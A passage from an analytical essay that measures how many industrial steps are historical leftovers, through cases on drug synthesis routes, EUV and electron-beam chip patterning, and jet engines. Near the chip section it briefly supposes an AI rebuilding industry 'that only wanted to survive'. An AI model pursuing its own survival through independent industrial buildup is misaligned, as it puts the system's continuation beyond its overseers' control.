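| 3 | Remove one carbon, giving an aldehyde | Insert carbon monoxide, giving ibuprofen |
| 4 | Attach nitrogen, giving an oxime | |
| 5 | Remove water, giving a nitrile | |
| 6 | Replace the nitrogen with oxygen, giving ibuprofen | |

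After the first step, the molecule is one carbon atom short of ibuprofen. The Boots route adds two carbons and removes one. It then makes the acid group in three steps, attaching a nitrogen atom and later removing it. In the BHC route, carbon monoxide supplies the missing carbon and one of the acid group's two oxygen atoms in a single reaction.

The shorter route also produces much less waste. Chemists usually judge a reaction by its yield, which ignores by-products. The Royal Society of Chemistry gives the example of a reaction with a respectable 86% yield that produces 278 grams of by-product for every 96 grams of product. Atom economy is a better measure here. It is the mass of the product divided by the mass of everything that reacts, assuming a perfect yield. For the BHC route, the reactants are isobutylbenzene, acetic anhydride, hydrogen and carbon monoxide, with these molecular masses:

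206 / (134 + 102 + 2 + 28) = 77%

The US Environmental Protection Agency, which gave BHC an award in 1997, rounds this to 80% in its citation, *Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge*. The only by-product is acetic acid, and recovering it brings the figure to almost 99%. Mureşan, in *Ibuprofen*, calculates 40% for the Boots route. Even with perfect yields, making a ton of ibuprofen therefore produces 1.5 tons of by-products by the Boots route and 0.3 tons by BHC's. This calculation leaves out the aluminum chloride that the Boots route uses up. At least one molecule of it binds to each molecule of ketone and becomes waste, which adds at least 0.65 tons. BHC uses hydrogen fluoride instead, and the plant recovers over 99.9% of it.

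Some of the missing steps reappear in the production of the chemicals that each route needs. The Boots route consumes ethyl chloroacetate, sodium ethoxide, hydroxylamine and aluminum chloride. Making these from common materials such as acetic acid, ethanol, chlorine and ammonia takes about seven operations. The BHC route needs hydrogen, carbon monoxide, hydrogen fluoride, a nickel catalyst, and a palladium catalyst with a phosphorus compound attached. Making these also takes about seven operations, starting from natural gas, minerals, metals and a few common chemicals. Including these operations brings the totals to about thirteen for the Boots route and ten for the BHC route, so the old route is 1.3 times as long as the new one rather than twice as long. The BHC plant is also harder to build, because hydrogen fluoride is corrosive and dangerous and the plant has to recycle nearly all of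 it.

### Why Boots didn't use the short route

Mark Murphy, a chemist at Celanese, thought of the three-step route to ibuprofen in a single evening in May 1984, while at a conference in Virginia. He had known nothing about the drug until a speaker there showed its structure on a slide, so he had no attachment to the existing process.

One part of the Boots route, the ketone, does look like a historical leftover, but it was still a good choice. Nichol, in *The Medicinal Chemistry of Ibuprofen*, recounts that Boots took the ketone from its process for ibufenac, an earlier drug it had abandoned because of side effects. Murphy arrived at the same ketone by working backward from the structure of ibuprofen.

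The new route is shorter because of the carbon monoxide step, which Boots couldn't have used in the 1960s. Monsanto discovered a rhodium catalyst for inserting carbon monoxide into methanol in 1968, the same year Boots received its American patent on ibuprofen. Celanese used that catalyst to make acetic acid, and Murphy adapted the idea. Getting the reaction to work on ibuprofen took longer. A Mitsubishi patent application from June 1984 reported a yield of only 17% with palladium, and Celanese chemists raised the yield over the next few years.

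Boots might have saved some steps with the chemistry of its time. Chemists already knew how to oxidize an aldehyde to an acid in one reaction, which in principle could have replaced the last three steps and given a four-step route. But aldehydes of this kind tend to lose a carbon atom and turn back into the ketone when oxidized, so the longer route through nitrogen compounds may have been worth it. The history ratio was 1.5 from the start if the four-step route would have been cheaper, and 1 if not.

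By 1992, the history ratio had risen to 2 for any plant still running the Boots process, assuming that the BHC route was the cheapest choice for a large new plant. Nobody had added a step to the Boots process. The discovery of the BHC route had moved the surplus from the knowledge ratio to the history ratio, where it would stay until the old plants closed. A high history ratio can therefore arise without any accumulation of layers, just because knowledge has improved faster than companies replace their plants.

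Drug companies have also had less reason than most to look for shorter routes. *Professors Trost and Sheldon’s Promotion of Catalytic Technologies, Atom Economy* (Murphy, 2023) reproduces the chemist Roger Sheldon's estimates of the waste that different industries produced around 1990. Oil refineries produced about 0.1 kilograms per kilogram of product, makers of bulk chemicals up to 5, and drug companies from 25 to more than 100. Bulk chemicals sell for pennies a pound, so their makers had spent decades finding catalysts that waste less. A company with a patented drug could afford the waste. The form-only view assumes that competition removes useless steps, which is a weak assumption for a product without competitors. Celanese became interested in ibuprofen because its patent was about to expire and the company expected large over-the-counter sales.

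### Islatravir and its nine enzymes

Islatravir is an HIV drug. Merck (2026) announced in April that American regulators had approved a tablet combining it with another drug, doravirine. Islatravir resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, a sugar with a base attached, but has an extra pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond.

Between 2005 and 2017, chemists published several routes to islatravir with 12 to 18 steps. *Biocatalysis* notes that they were long partly because of protecting groups, which are temporary caps that stop a reagent from reacting with the wrong part of the molecule. Each cap can add as many as two steps, one to attach it and one to remove it, and neither builds any of the final product.

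The chemists who developed islatravir used protecting groups because most ordinary reagents react with all the similar groups on a sugar. They had no old islatravir factory to accommodate and could design the route freely, so the protecting groups weren't left over from an earlier process. Proponents of the accumulation view expect a good share of industrial steps to serve only other steps, and adding and removing protecting groups fits this description. Counting such steps would therefore overstate the role of history.

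In 2019, Merck published a three-step route with a yield of 51% in *Design of an in vitro biocatalytic cascade for the manufacture of islatravir* (2019). It needs no protecting groups because enzymes do all the chemistry, and an enzyme can react with one part of a molecule and leave a nearly identical part alone. Bacteria have three enzymes that break down the building blocks of DNA, and the reactions are reversible. Merck's chemists made them run backward and put two more enzymes in front of them:

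1. Galactose oxidase oxidizes one end of 2-ethynylglycerol, a small molecule with two identical ends. The choice of end determines whether the drug comes out in its left-handed or right-handed form.
2. Pantothenate kinase attaches a phosphate group.
3. An aldolase joins the result to acetaldehyde, which completes the sugar.
4. Phosphopentomutase moves the phosphate to another position on the sugar.
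5. Purine nucleoside phosphorylase replaces the phosphate with the base.

Four auxiliary enzymes keep these reactions going. Two support the oxidase, one of them by destroying the hydrogen peroxide that the oxidase produces. A third replenishes the supply of phosphate. *Harnessing nature's biosynthetic capacity to facilitate total synthesis* explains that free phosphate drives the last reaction backward, so Merck added a fourth enzyme, sucrose phosphorylase, to remove it. Without this enzyme, most of the product would break down again.

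How much shorter the new route is depends on what counts as a step. Merck's own paper claims only that it has fewer than half as many steps as earlier routes, and World Pharmaceuticals' *Natural reaction* gives the same figure for steps and operations together. Counting each main reaction separately gives five steps. The starting material must also be made, and *Development of an Efficient Route to 2-Ethynylglycerol for the Synthesis of Islatravir* (2021) describes making it from dihydroxyacetone, which can be bought, in at least two more reactions. With those included, the new route has at least seven steps, and the old ones are at most 1.7 to 2.6 times as long, rather than four to six times. This comparison is still imperfect, because the earlier routes start from other purchased materials.

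Merck and the protein engineering company Codexis had to modify all five main enzymes, because natural enzymes typically work on only a few substances and perform poorly outside the cell. They used directed evolution, which means producing many mutants, keeping the best and repeating. Siedentop and Rosenthal report that galactose oxidase went through twelve rounds, which replaced 34 of its amino acids and made it eleven times as active. Scaling up this enzyme's reaction also took substantial work. *Development of a Biocatalytic Aerobic Oxidation for the Manufacturing Route to Islatravir* (2023) reports a 90% yield at a scale of more than 20 kilograms.

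New knowledge again accounts for most of the shortening, because the evolved enzymes didn't exist when chemists designed the first routes. Merck also developed an eight-step route, with a yield of 30%, that replaces the first enzyme with a chemical reaction, so better chemistry probably accounts for some of the reduction.

### What it takes to make the enzymes

Making the nine enzymes adds five operations, which brings the whole route to about twelve. Four of them are growing microbes, collecting them, breaking them open and purifying the enzyme, and the fifth is fixing three of the enzymes to a solid support. The microbes differ mainly in their DNA, so one set of equipment can produce all nine enzymes, and a shared process counts only once in an industrial base. If the first four operations were counted separately for each enzyme, they would come to 36, twice the number of steps in the longest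 old route. The old routes would also grow if the count included the steps needed to make their reagents.

Siedentop and Rosenthal note that studies of enzyme routes often leave out the production of the enzymes, and they collect estimates of 938 to 18,500 kilograms of waste per kilogram of enzyme. These estimates come from tiny laboratory batches, so a factory should produce less waste. The same paper reports that one six-enzyme process yields only 1.3 kilograms of product per kilogram of enzyme, while a highly optimized process can yield more than 100. At the lowest waste estimate, the first process would generate about 720 kilograms of waste per kilogram of product and the second about 9. Sheldon's range for ordinary drug manufacturing was 25 to more than 100 kilograms, so an enzyme route could produce far less waste than a conventional one or far more.

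Islatravir is also an odd product to put so much effort into, because each tablet contains only a quarter of a milligram, so a kilogram is enough for four million tablets. A company that already has experts in enzyme evolution may find the project worthwhile. But since the world's supply would fit in a small room, someone starting an industry from nothing might prefer to put up with twelve or more steps of ordinary chemistry.

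### Routes planned by computer

Planning a route is partly a search problem. A program starts with the finished molecule, looks for a known reaction that could produce it, and repeats this for each ingredient until every remaining ingredient can be bought. The program can easily start over for every drug, unlike the chemists at a drug company.

Chemists have carried out some of these plans. In 2018, Bartosz Grzybowski's group used a program called Chematica to plan routes to eight molecules, most of them medically useful, and all eight routes worked in the laboratory. In 2023, chemists at the University of Michigan used software designed to minimize the number of steps, and made the plant compound stemoamide in three. These results are old for AI, and current systems can probably do better. But the researchers chose the molecules, so the results don't show how much a program could shorten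 the route to an ordinary drug. Larger benchmarks compare computer-generated routes with routes from patents, but generally nobody runs the reactions.

Recent industry prizes don't settle the matter either. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable gave its 2025 and 2026 *Industry Awards* for data science to projects in optimizing processes and designing molecules, neither of which requires a shorter route.

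A planner restricted to known reactions would be a good way to measure surplus steps. Someone could pick a hundred marketed drugs at random, give the program the same starting materials that the factories buy, and test its best routes in the laboratory. Any steps it saved would have been there because of history or the pursuit of low cost, since the program would use no new chemistry. An AI that also invented reactions or enzymes might find much shorter routes, but these would be little evidence of historical accident.

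### How much shorter a typical drug could be

By published step counts, the old route was twice as long as the new one for ibuprofen, 3.3 times as long for molnupiravir and four to six times as long for islatravir. All three redesigns won a Green Chemistry Challenge Award, which the EPA established in 1996 and the American Chemical Society now runs. The award recognizes unusually large improvements, and GC&E Conference's *2025 Green Chemistry Challenge Award Winners* (2026) counts only 150 winners in the award's first thirty years, many of them unrelated to drugs. Another prize, from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable, went to a team that cut seven steps to three by starting from a widely available natural product. Those counts exclude the part of the synthesis that a living organism does.

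Failed redesigns attract less attention. The laboratory that developed the ibuprofen route also developed a new process for acetaminophen, which ran from 1990 until 2001 and stopped because it couldn't compete. The laboratory's project to make the industrial chemical 1,3-propanediol never reached production. Siedentop and Rosenthal describe a similar case with the malaria drug artemisinin. Sanofi built a plant that used engineered yeast and could make 50 to 60 tons a year, about a third of what the world needed. Extracting the drug from sweet wormwood was still cheaper, and Sanofi sold the plant.

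The possible savings look smaller in a broader sample. In 2006, chemists from GlaxoSmithKline, AstraZeneca and Pfizer published a count of the reactions in their routes to 128 drug candidates. The average route had about eight steps, and about a fifth of all the reactions attached or removed protecting groups. Eliminating all of those reactions and changing nothing else would reduce the average to about 6.4 steps, so the old routes would be 1.25 times as long as the new ones. Most redesigns couldn't eliminate them all, but some could save steps in other ways.

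A reasonable guess is that today's methods could remove 10 to 30% of the steps from a typical drug route, which would make current routes about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as they need to be. The figure could be higher for drugs that have been sold for decades, because regulators have to approve changes to a manufacturing process and a company may keep an outdated route to avoid seeking approval. It could be lower for generic drugs whose makers have competed on price for years. Only part of the reduction would come from removing historical leftovers, because today's methods include many reactions that nobody knew when the routes were designed.

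## Chip patterning with and without extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmaking is a better example of a workaround than the old routes for synthesizing drugs, which were long mainly because chemists didn't yet know shorter ones. For years, chipmakers needed finer lines than their best machines could print, so they ran each wafer through the same machines several times. Then one company built a machine that can print many of those lines in a single pass.

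### How a chip gets its pattern

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a thin disk of silicon, called a wafer. Transistors lie at the bottom, and the layers above contain the metal wires that connect them. Factories make the patterns by lithography:

1. Coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the resist, and bake it.
2. Project light onto the film through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern.
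3. Wash away the parts of the film that the light has made soluble.
4. Etch the material that is now uncovered.
5. Strip off the rest of the film and clean the wafer.

A real cycle can include dozens of steps, according to *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023), because there are extra films under the resist and the factory repeatedly polishes and inspects the wafer. An advanced chip has around 100 layers.

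The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Light spreads out as it passes through the slits of a mask, and narrower slits spread it more. If the lens misses too much of the spread light, the lines blur into an even gray. The narrowest line that one exposure can print, in a row of equal lines and gaps, is

line width = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. The factor *k* depends on the resist and the lighting but can't go below 0.25. The standard laser has a wavelength of 193 nm, and a film of water between the lens and the wafer (hence "immersion" lithography) raises the aperture to 1.35. That gives a limit of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering puts it at 40 nm in practice. This limit applies to half the pitch, which is the distance from one line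 to the next, so the pitch can't be much less than 80 nm.

The "7 nm" generation, which reached the market around 2018, needed wires with a pitch of about 40 nm. (The names of chip generations no longer refer to any particular dimension.)

### Printing finer lines with the same light

The simplest way around the limit is to split a dense pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. This takes two full cycles for one layer, and the second pattern has to line up with the first to within a few nanometers.

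Another method needs only one exposure to form the lines. The factory prints widely spaced lines and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film from above until only the parts on the sides of the lines remain, then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thinner ones behind, so the pitch halves. Doing this twice is called quadruple patterning, and it can turn a pitch of 128 nm into 32 nm. Each doubling adds at least three operations (depositing the film, etching it back and removing the old lines). The result is a plain grating, so the factory needs more exposures to cut the lines wherever a wire should end.

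The Belgian research institute imec (2019) reached a pitch of 16 nm by doubling three times, though it called the process extremely long and complex. These methods are all workarounds, and the industry hadn't planned to rely on them for so long. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the industry once expected 193 nm light to reach its limit at the 45 nm generation.

### How many steps a new light source removes

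Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The first production machines have an aperture of 0.33, for which the formula gives a line width of about 10 nm. In practice, according to imec, single exposures stop working at a pitch of 30 to 32 nm, or lines of about 15 nm, partly because of random defects. Those lines are still much finer than immersion can print.

In 2016, ASML, the Dutch company that makes and sells the EUV machines, projected that a 7 nm chip would take 34 lithography steps with immersion and 9 with EUV alone. Chipmakers didn't end up making chips with EUV alone. A lithography director at Intel told Semiconductor Engineering at the time that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three ordinary masks to be worth its cost, and that Intel would keep using immersion wherever it could.

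Intel has since reported results for a newer machine with an aperture of 0.55, known as high-NA. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, describe a metal layer on which one high-NA exposure replaced three ordinary EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. The wafer still needs coating, baking, developing and etching with the single exposure. IBM's data from the same conference imply that the old method takes about twice as many steps as the new one, so roughly 40 steps became 20.

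The savings are proportionally smaller for the whole chip. Three exposures that take 40 steps average about 13 steps each. At that rate, eliminating 25 of ASML's 34 lithography steps would remove about 330 operations. A chip of this kind takes something like a thousand operations, so the immersion route would be about 1.3 times as long as the EUV route, compared with 3.8 times when only lithography steps are counted. Patel and Koch say that high-NA lowers costs on just three layers of Intel's next process. Saving 20 steps on each layer would remove 60 operations, or around 5% of the total.

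EUV removed the need for one set of workarounds, but others began to accumulate within two process generations. Patel and colleagues report that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's 5 nm process already exposes one layer more than once with EUV, that its 3 nm process does so for several layers, and that 2 nm processes could need more than ten such steps.

### What moved into the machine

Some of the work that EUV removed from the factory has moved into building the EUV machine. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to send it through a vacuum and direct it with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, lasers hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at 200,000°C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce.

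An EUV machine is often said to have 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers across all its products. Neither number is a count of distinct parts or processes, because tens of thousands of the parts are bolts and many of the suppliers also work on ASML's immersion machines. EUV's development time is better documented. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019, after billions of euros of research. The light source caused much of the delay. In 2016, it produced 80 watts, enough to expose 75 wafers an hour, and chipmakers wanted 250 watts before they would use it in production. Today's sources deliver about 600 watts. An EUV machine now costs around $250 million, and a high-NA machine weighs 150 tons and costs nearly $400 million.

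Whether EUV made chipmaking simpler depends on whether one counts the steps needed to make a chip or the different technologies needed across the whole industrial base. EUV reduces the number of steps, counting each pass through a machine as one. But it enlarges the base by adding a tin-droplet source, a powerful laser, a new kind of mirror and a new kind of mask, and it doesn't remove the older immersion machines, which chipmakers still use for most layers. Multiple patterning adds almost nothing to the base because it repeats coating, exposing, depositing and etching, which the factory does anyway, so it was the simpler option by the second measure.

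An extreme ultraviolet machine is worth building because it saves steps on millions of wafers, so a base that makes only a few chips might do better without one.

### Chipmaking in China without EUV

China is a good test of how far chipmakers can get without EUV. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had to improve its chips through multiple patterning alone.

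Chip patterning without extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has come further than many people expected. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and compared it with a chip from TSMC's N6 process, which uses some EUV. The SMIC chip has 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 107.7 million for the TSMC chip. SMIC's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which takes quadruple patterning, while the finest on N6 have a pitch of about 40 nm and need only double patterning.

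Two industries have reached about the same density by different routes, and the route without EUV takes more steps. Nobody outside SMIC has published how many steps SMIC's process takes. The earlier estimate of 1.3 is probably near the upper limit, since N6 also uses EUV on only a few layers. Some of SMIC's extra patterning also supports other design choices, such as packing in more wires per transistor.

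The longer route seems to ruin many more chips. Bloomberg reported that only about 20% of the largest AI chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, come out right, Tom's Hardware notes. That was on N+2, the process before N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that N+3 works for phones but won't be viable for data center chips, which are much bigger. Size matters because one defect can spoil a whole chip. In the simplest model, the share of good chips is

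yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei reduced the size of the main silicon pieces in its AI chips from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably because of SMIC's low yields. If 20% of the larger pieces worked, then under the model 38% of the smaller ones would work, as would 71% of phone processors of 140 square millimeters. The extra steps only partly explain the low yields, since SMIC is also newer to this kind of manufacturing than TSMC.

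Further progress this way looks expensive. Ahmad and Wagner think that SMIC could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but more layers would need quadruple patterning, and each layer would leave less room for error. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that experts think more advances of this kind are unlikely to be economically viable.

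Even so, this is already a large industry. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025.

China's chip industry still depends on foreign equipment. SMIC prints its chips with immersion machines bought from ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) says that a state-owned company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026, and that many critical parts still come from Japan. China's own suppliers provide over 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that its factories buy, but only 18% of the lithography equipment.

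China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's design. Reuters reported that it produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team couldn't make the prototype as compact as ASML's machine and built it many times larger to get more power. It has used parts salvaged from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and it has struggled most to find mirrors as good as Zeiss's. The project can't show whether engineers starting from nothing would need as many parts, because its engineers are copying a machine they already know.

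Other Chinese groups are working on different ways to make the same light:

| Light source | Published result | Commercial requirement or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state laser hitting tin (Lin Nan's team) | 3.42% of the laser energy becomes EUV | About 5.5% |
| Electric discharge assisted by a laser (Harbin Institute of Technology) | About 100 watts | About 600 watts from ASML's sources |
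| Prototype from the start-up Langdao Silex | 15 watts | About 600 watts from ASML's sources |
| Electrons in a storage ring (Tsinghua University) | A concept for a ring 100 to 150 meters around | Still an academic project |

Langdao Silex says that 90% of the parts in its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. Experts who spoke to the Korea Herald for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. These forecasts cover different things, since the light source is only one component of the machine.

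These designs show that the source could have taken a different form. They are much weaker evidence that the complexity could have been different, because each would still need the mirrors, the vacuum, the masks and a stage that positions the wafer to within about a nanometer.

### Writing chips with electrons

Byrnes's example uses an electron-beam machine instead of a light source. The machine steers a thin beam of electrons across the resist and draws the pattern point by point. It works much like an electron microscope, needs no mask, and can draw finer lines than EUV can print. Byrnes argues that it is also far easier to build, and that an AI that was rebuilding industry could make up for the machines' slowness by filling huge warehouses with millions of them.

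Electron-beam writers are very slow. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 0.071 square meters. A pixel 10 nm on a side covers 10⁻¹⁶ square meters, so one layer has about 7 × 10¹⁴ pixels. At a billion pixels a second, one beam needs about 700,000 seconds, or a little over eight days, to write one layer of one wafer. In that time, ASML's 2016 EUV machine, at 75 wafers an hour, would have exposed about 15,000 wafers, and a current EUV machine, at around 200 an hour, would expose nearly 40,000.

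If it takes 40,000 beams to replace one $250 million scanner, each beam has to cost less than about $6,000 to compete. Electron-beam writers for fine features usually cost a million dollars or more. Mass production would lower that cost, but hardly by more than a factor of a hundred.

The assumed speed may be too high. Electrons arrive at random, so each pixel needs several hundred of them to print reliably. With a typical dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, a 10 nm pixel gets about 600 electrons, and a billion pixels a second requires a current of 100 nanoamperes. Electrons repel each other, so it is hard to focus that much current into such a small spot. Machines that draw very fine features often use about one nanoampere, and at that current a layer takes over two years.

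But the beam can skip the parts of a layer that don't need exposing, and most layers are much coarser than 10 nm. In SMIC's chip, only the lowest few layers of wires have pitches under 50 nm, and the top two have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm. Drawing a layer with 100 nm pixels instead of 10 nm ones takes a hundredth as many pixels.

Suppose that all 100 layers need the full eight days. A million beams could then complete about 37,000 wafers a month:

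1,000,000 beams / (100 layers × 8.2 days) ≈ 1,220 wafers a day

That is between the two estimates for China's advanced chips, so Byrnes's warehouses would be a serious industry. If only 20 of the layers needed fine patterning and the others took almost no time, output would be five times as high. At a current of one nanoampere, output would be a hundredth as high. An AI that needed few chips could start with far fewer machines. A thousand beams at the faster speed could pattern 37 wafers a month, enough for perhaps 2,000 large chips if none failed.

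The beam also has to stay accurate for eight days. If the wafer warms by one degree, it grows by nearly 0.8 micrometers, or almost 80 pixels, so the machine has to check its position repeatedly against marks on the wafer. A million machines that each broke down once a year would need about 2,700 repairs a day. These repairs would add a lot of the robot work that Lee thinks will be difficult, but no new kinds of process to the industrial base.

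Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by using many beams at once. The Dutch company Mapper spent years on a machine that would write wafers with thousands of beams, and went bankrupt in 2018. Another company, Multibeam, planned to print the lines with immersion lithography and use electron beams only for the cuts. Both approaches make the individual machine more complicated, which gives up some of the simplicity that attracted Byrnes. A third approach is to write one master pattern slowly with electrons and press copies of it into soft resist. Canon has sold machines of this kind since 2023. The stamps wear out and can leave defects, but this may be a better choice than using many beams for a builder who cares more about simplicity than yield.

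### The steps that stay the same

Even if electron beams worked perfectly, the factory would still have to do nearly everything else. One can see how much is left by counting each kind of operation once, however often a wafer goes through it:

| Stage | Immersion only | Immersion and EUV | Electron beams only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From quartz to polished wafer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Making masks | 5 | 6 | 0 |
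| Patterning the resist | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Building up the layers | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Testing and packaging | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 38 | 31 |

The first stage turns quartz into raw silicon, converts that to a gas, distills the gas, deposits pure silicon from it, grows a crystal, saws the crystal into wafers, and grinds, etches and polishes them. Making a mask means polishing a glass plate, coating it with metal, writing the pattern, etching it and checking for errors. Mask makers already write the pattern with an electron beam, so today's industry has electron-beam machines too. EUV masks also need a mirror coating, and EUV adds a second kind of exposure to the patterning stage. Building the layers requires oxidation, annealing, chemical deposition, sputtering, crystal growth, ion implantation, plasma etching, wet cleaning, polishing, copper plating and inspection. Finally, the factory tests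 the chips, thins the wafer, saws it up, solders the chips to a base, seals the joints and attaches the outer contacts.

By this count, the present industry has 38 kinds of operation, about 1.2 times the 31 that an electron-beam industry would have. The table leaves out the long supply chains behind some of these operations, which provide the resist, the very pure gases and water, and the pumps. Patel and colleagues estimate that lithography accounts for about 35% of the cost of a 3 nm process, which leaves 65% for the rest. The rest is also difficult. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarizes a report by the think tank CSIS, which found that only about 75% of the units of one Huawei AI chip survived packaging alone.

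But the table understates the savings in machinery. Electron beams would replace the immersion and EUV scanners, which are probably the two hardest machines in the factory to build. Counting every operation needed to make the machines would give a ratio larger than 1.2, but nobody has published such a count. Byrnes is right that there is a much simpler way to pattern a chip. His claim that the whole supply chain could be very much simpler is true only if most of the other 30 or so operations have similar shortcuts.

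An AI could also accept worse chips. A Chinese company already mass-produces a simpler scanner for the 90 nm generation, which dates from the early 2000s. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so simplifying chipmaking this way would require more power plants. This breaks the rule of holding performance fixed, but an AI that only wanted to survive wouldn't have to follow it.

### History, cost or knowledge?

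Multiple patterning gives the accumulation view little support, even though it consists of patches on an old machine. The history ratio depends on what a new plant would leave out, and chipmakers often build new plants. These still use immersion for most layers and EUV for the finest, and they expose some layers twice. Patel and Koch conclude from IBM's data that two ordinary EUV exposures are cheaper than one high-NA exposure. A company that starts afresh therefore has good reason to keep the longer process, and the history ratio is close to 1.

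The clearest historical leftover is the size of the mask, which has been 6 by 6 inches since the 1980s. The optics of the high-NA machine can print only half the usual area from a mask of this size, so the factory has to stitch a large chip together from two exposures. A mask of 6 by 12 inches would avoid this and raise the machine's output by 23 to 50%. But every machine that makes, coats, writes, cleans or carries masks would have to change at the same time, which is a pure case of what David calls technical interrelatedness. ASML says that larger masks might arrive early in the next decade, and Patel and Koch point out that ASML would probably earn more by selling customers two scanners than one better one. Still, stitching adds only one exposure per layer, so three high-NA layers need three extra exposures in a process of about a thousand operations.

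SMIC uses extra steps because restrictions keep it from buying EUV machines, not because of old equipment. It would buy the machines if it could, and its process may well be the cheapest one available without them. If the restrictions ended and Chinese factories kept quadruple patterning for decades because they had built everything around it, that would be lock-in. China now requires new factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, which makes this outcome more likely.

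Before 2019, the surplus steps counted mostly toward the knowledge ratio. People understood in principle that a shorter wavelength would print finer lines, but nobody could make a light source bright enough for production. Someone who had known in 2010 how to build today's EUV machine could have skipped much of the multiple patterning that followed, though the machine itself would have been more complicated.

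Most of what is left today belongs to the aim ratio. Electron beams are a known method that would simplify the industrial base, but chipmakers reject them because they are slow and expensive. The aim ratio is at least 1.2 by the count of operations above. Lithography alone can't show that it is much higher, because most of chipmaking happens between exposures.

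## Jet engines from a few hundred parts to more than twenty thousand

Makers of jet engines have kept most of their workarounds and added more, whereas chipmakers dropped some of theirs once they had a better light source. Arthur, whose adoption model explains how chance can determine which technology wins, also has a theory of what happens to the winner afterwards. Jet engines are his main example.

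In Arthur's *Technologies and Improvement* (2008), engineers have two ways to improve a design that has reached a limit. They can swap in a better part, such as a blade made of a stronger alloy, or they can add a subsystem as a workaround, which Arthur calls structural deepening. The new subsystem has limits too, so it soon needs subsystems of its own. In the compressor, which squeezes the air before the fuel burns, the additions went like this:

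1. Engineers put several compressors in a row to raise the pressure.
2. The row worked badly at some speeds and altitudes, so they added guide vanes to regulate the incoming air.
3. The vanes needed sensors and controls to adjust them.
4. The compressed air could suddenly blow backward through the engine, so they added valves to release it.
5. The valves needed sensors and controls as well.

Arthur thinks that this continues until the design is "encrusted" and further improvement costs too much, and then a new principle replaces it. The jet engine was once such a principle. Arthur (1993) points out in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* that it replaced piston engines that had become hopelessly complicated. The largest ended up with 28 cylinders and 56 spark plugs.

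### Counting the parts

According to Arthur, the prototype that the British engineer Frank Whittle built in 1936 had a few hundred parts, while a modern engine has more than 22,000 and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. Whittle himself dated the first test to April 1937, in an account reproduced in Cohen and Knell's *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (1996). The largest engine today, built for Boeing's 777X, has 35,370 parts and has reached a record 134,300 pounds of thrust, according to GE Aerospace's *GE9X Engine*.

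Whittle designed the first engine for 1,200 pounds of thrust, according to Australian Aviation's *Developing The Jet Engine*. It would take 112 of these engines to match the GE9X's record thrust, and at 300 parts each, they would have about 34,000 parts in total. The number of parts per pound of thrust has therefore hardly changed in over eighty years. But the 112 engines would burn several times as much fuel, and they would contain only 300 different kinds of part, while the GE9X must have far more.

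Part counts also depend heavily on who is counting. Rolls-Royce's *Trent XWB in focus* gives 18,000 parts for the engine of the Airbus A350. When the thousandth engine of the main version was delivered, Rolls-Royce (2021) said that the thousand had taken more than 25 million parts, or more than 25,000 each, and more than 6,000 assembly steps per engine. The higher figure may include small fasteners that the lower one leaves out. A difference of 20 or 30% between two engines means little unless the same people counted both.

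### What the extra compressor stages bought

Higher pressure saves fuel. In an ideal gas turbine, the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work depends only on the pressure ratio, which is the pressure after the compressor divided by the pressure before it:

efficiency = 1 − (pressure ratio)^(−0.286)

Whittle aimed for a pressure ratio of about 4, which gives an ideal thermal efficiency of 33%. The GE9X reaches a ratio of 60, which gives 69%. Real engines fall well short of both figures, but the higher ratio still makes them more efficient.

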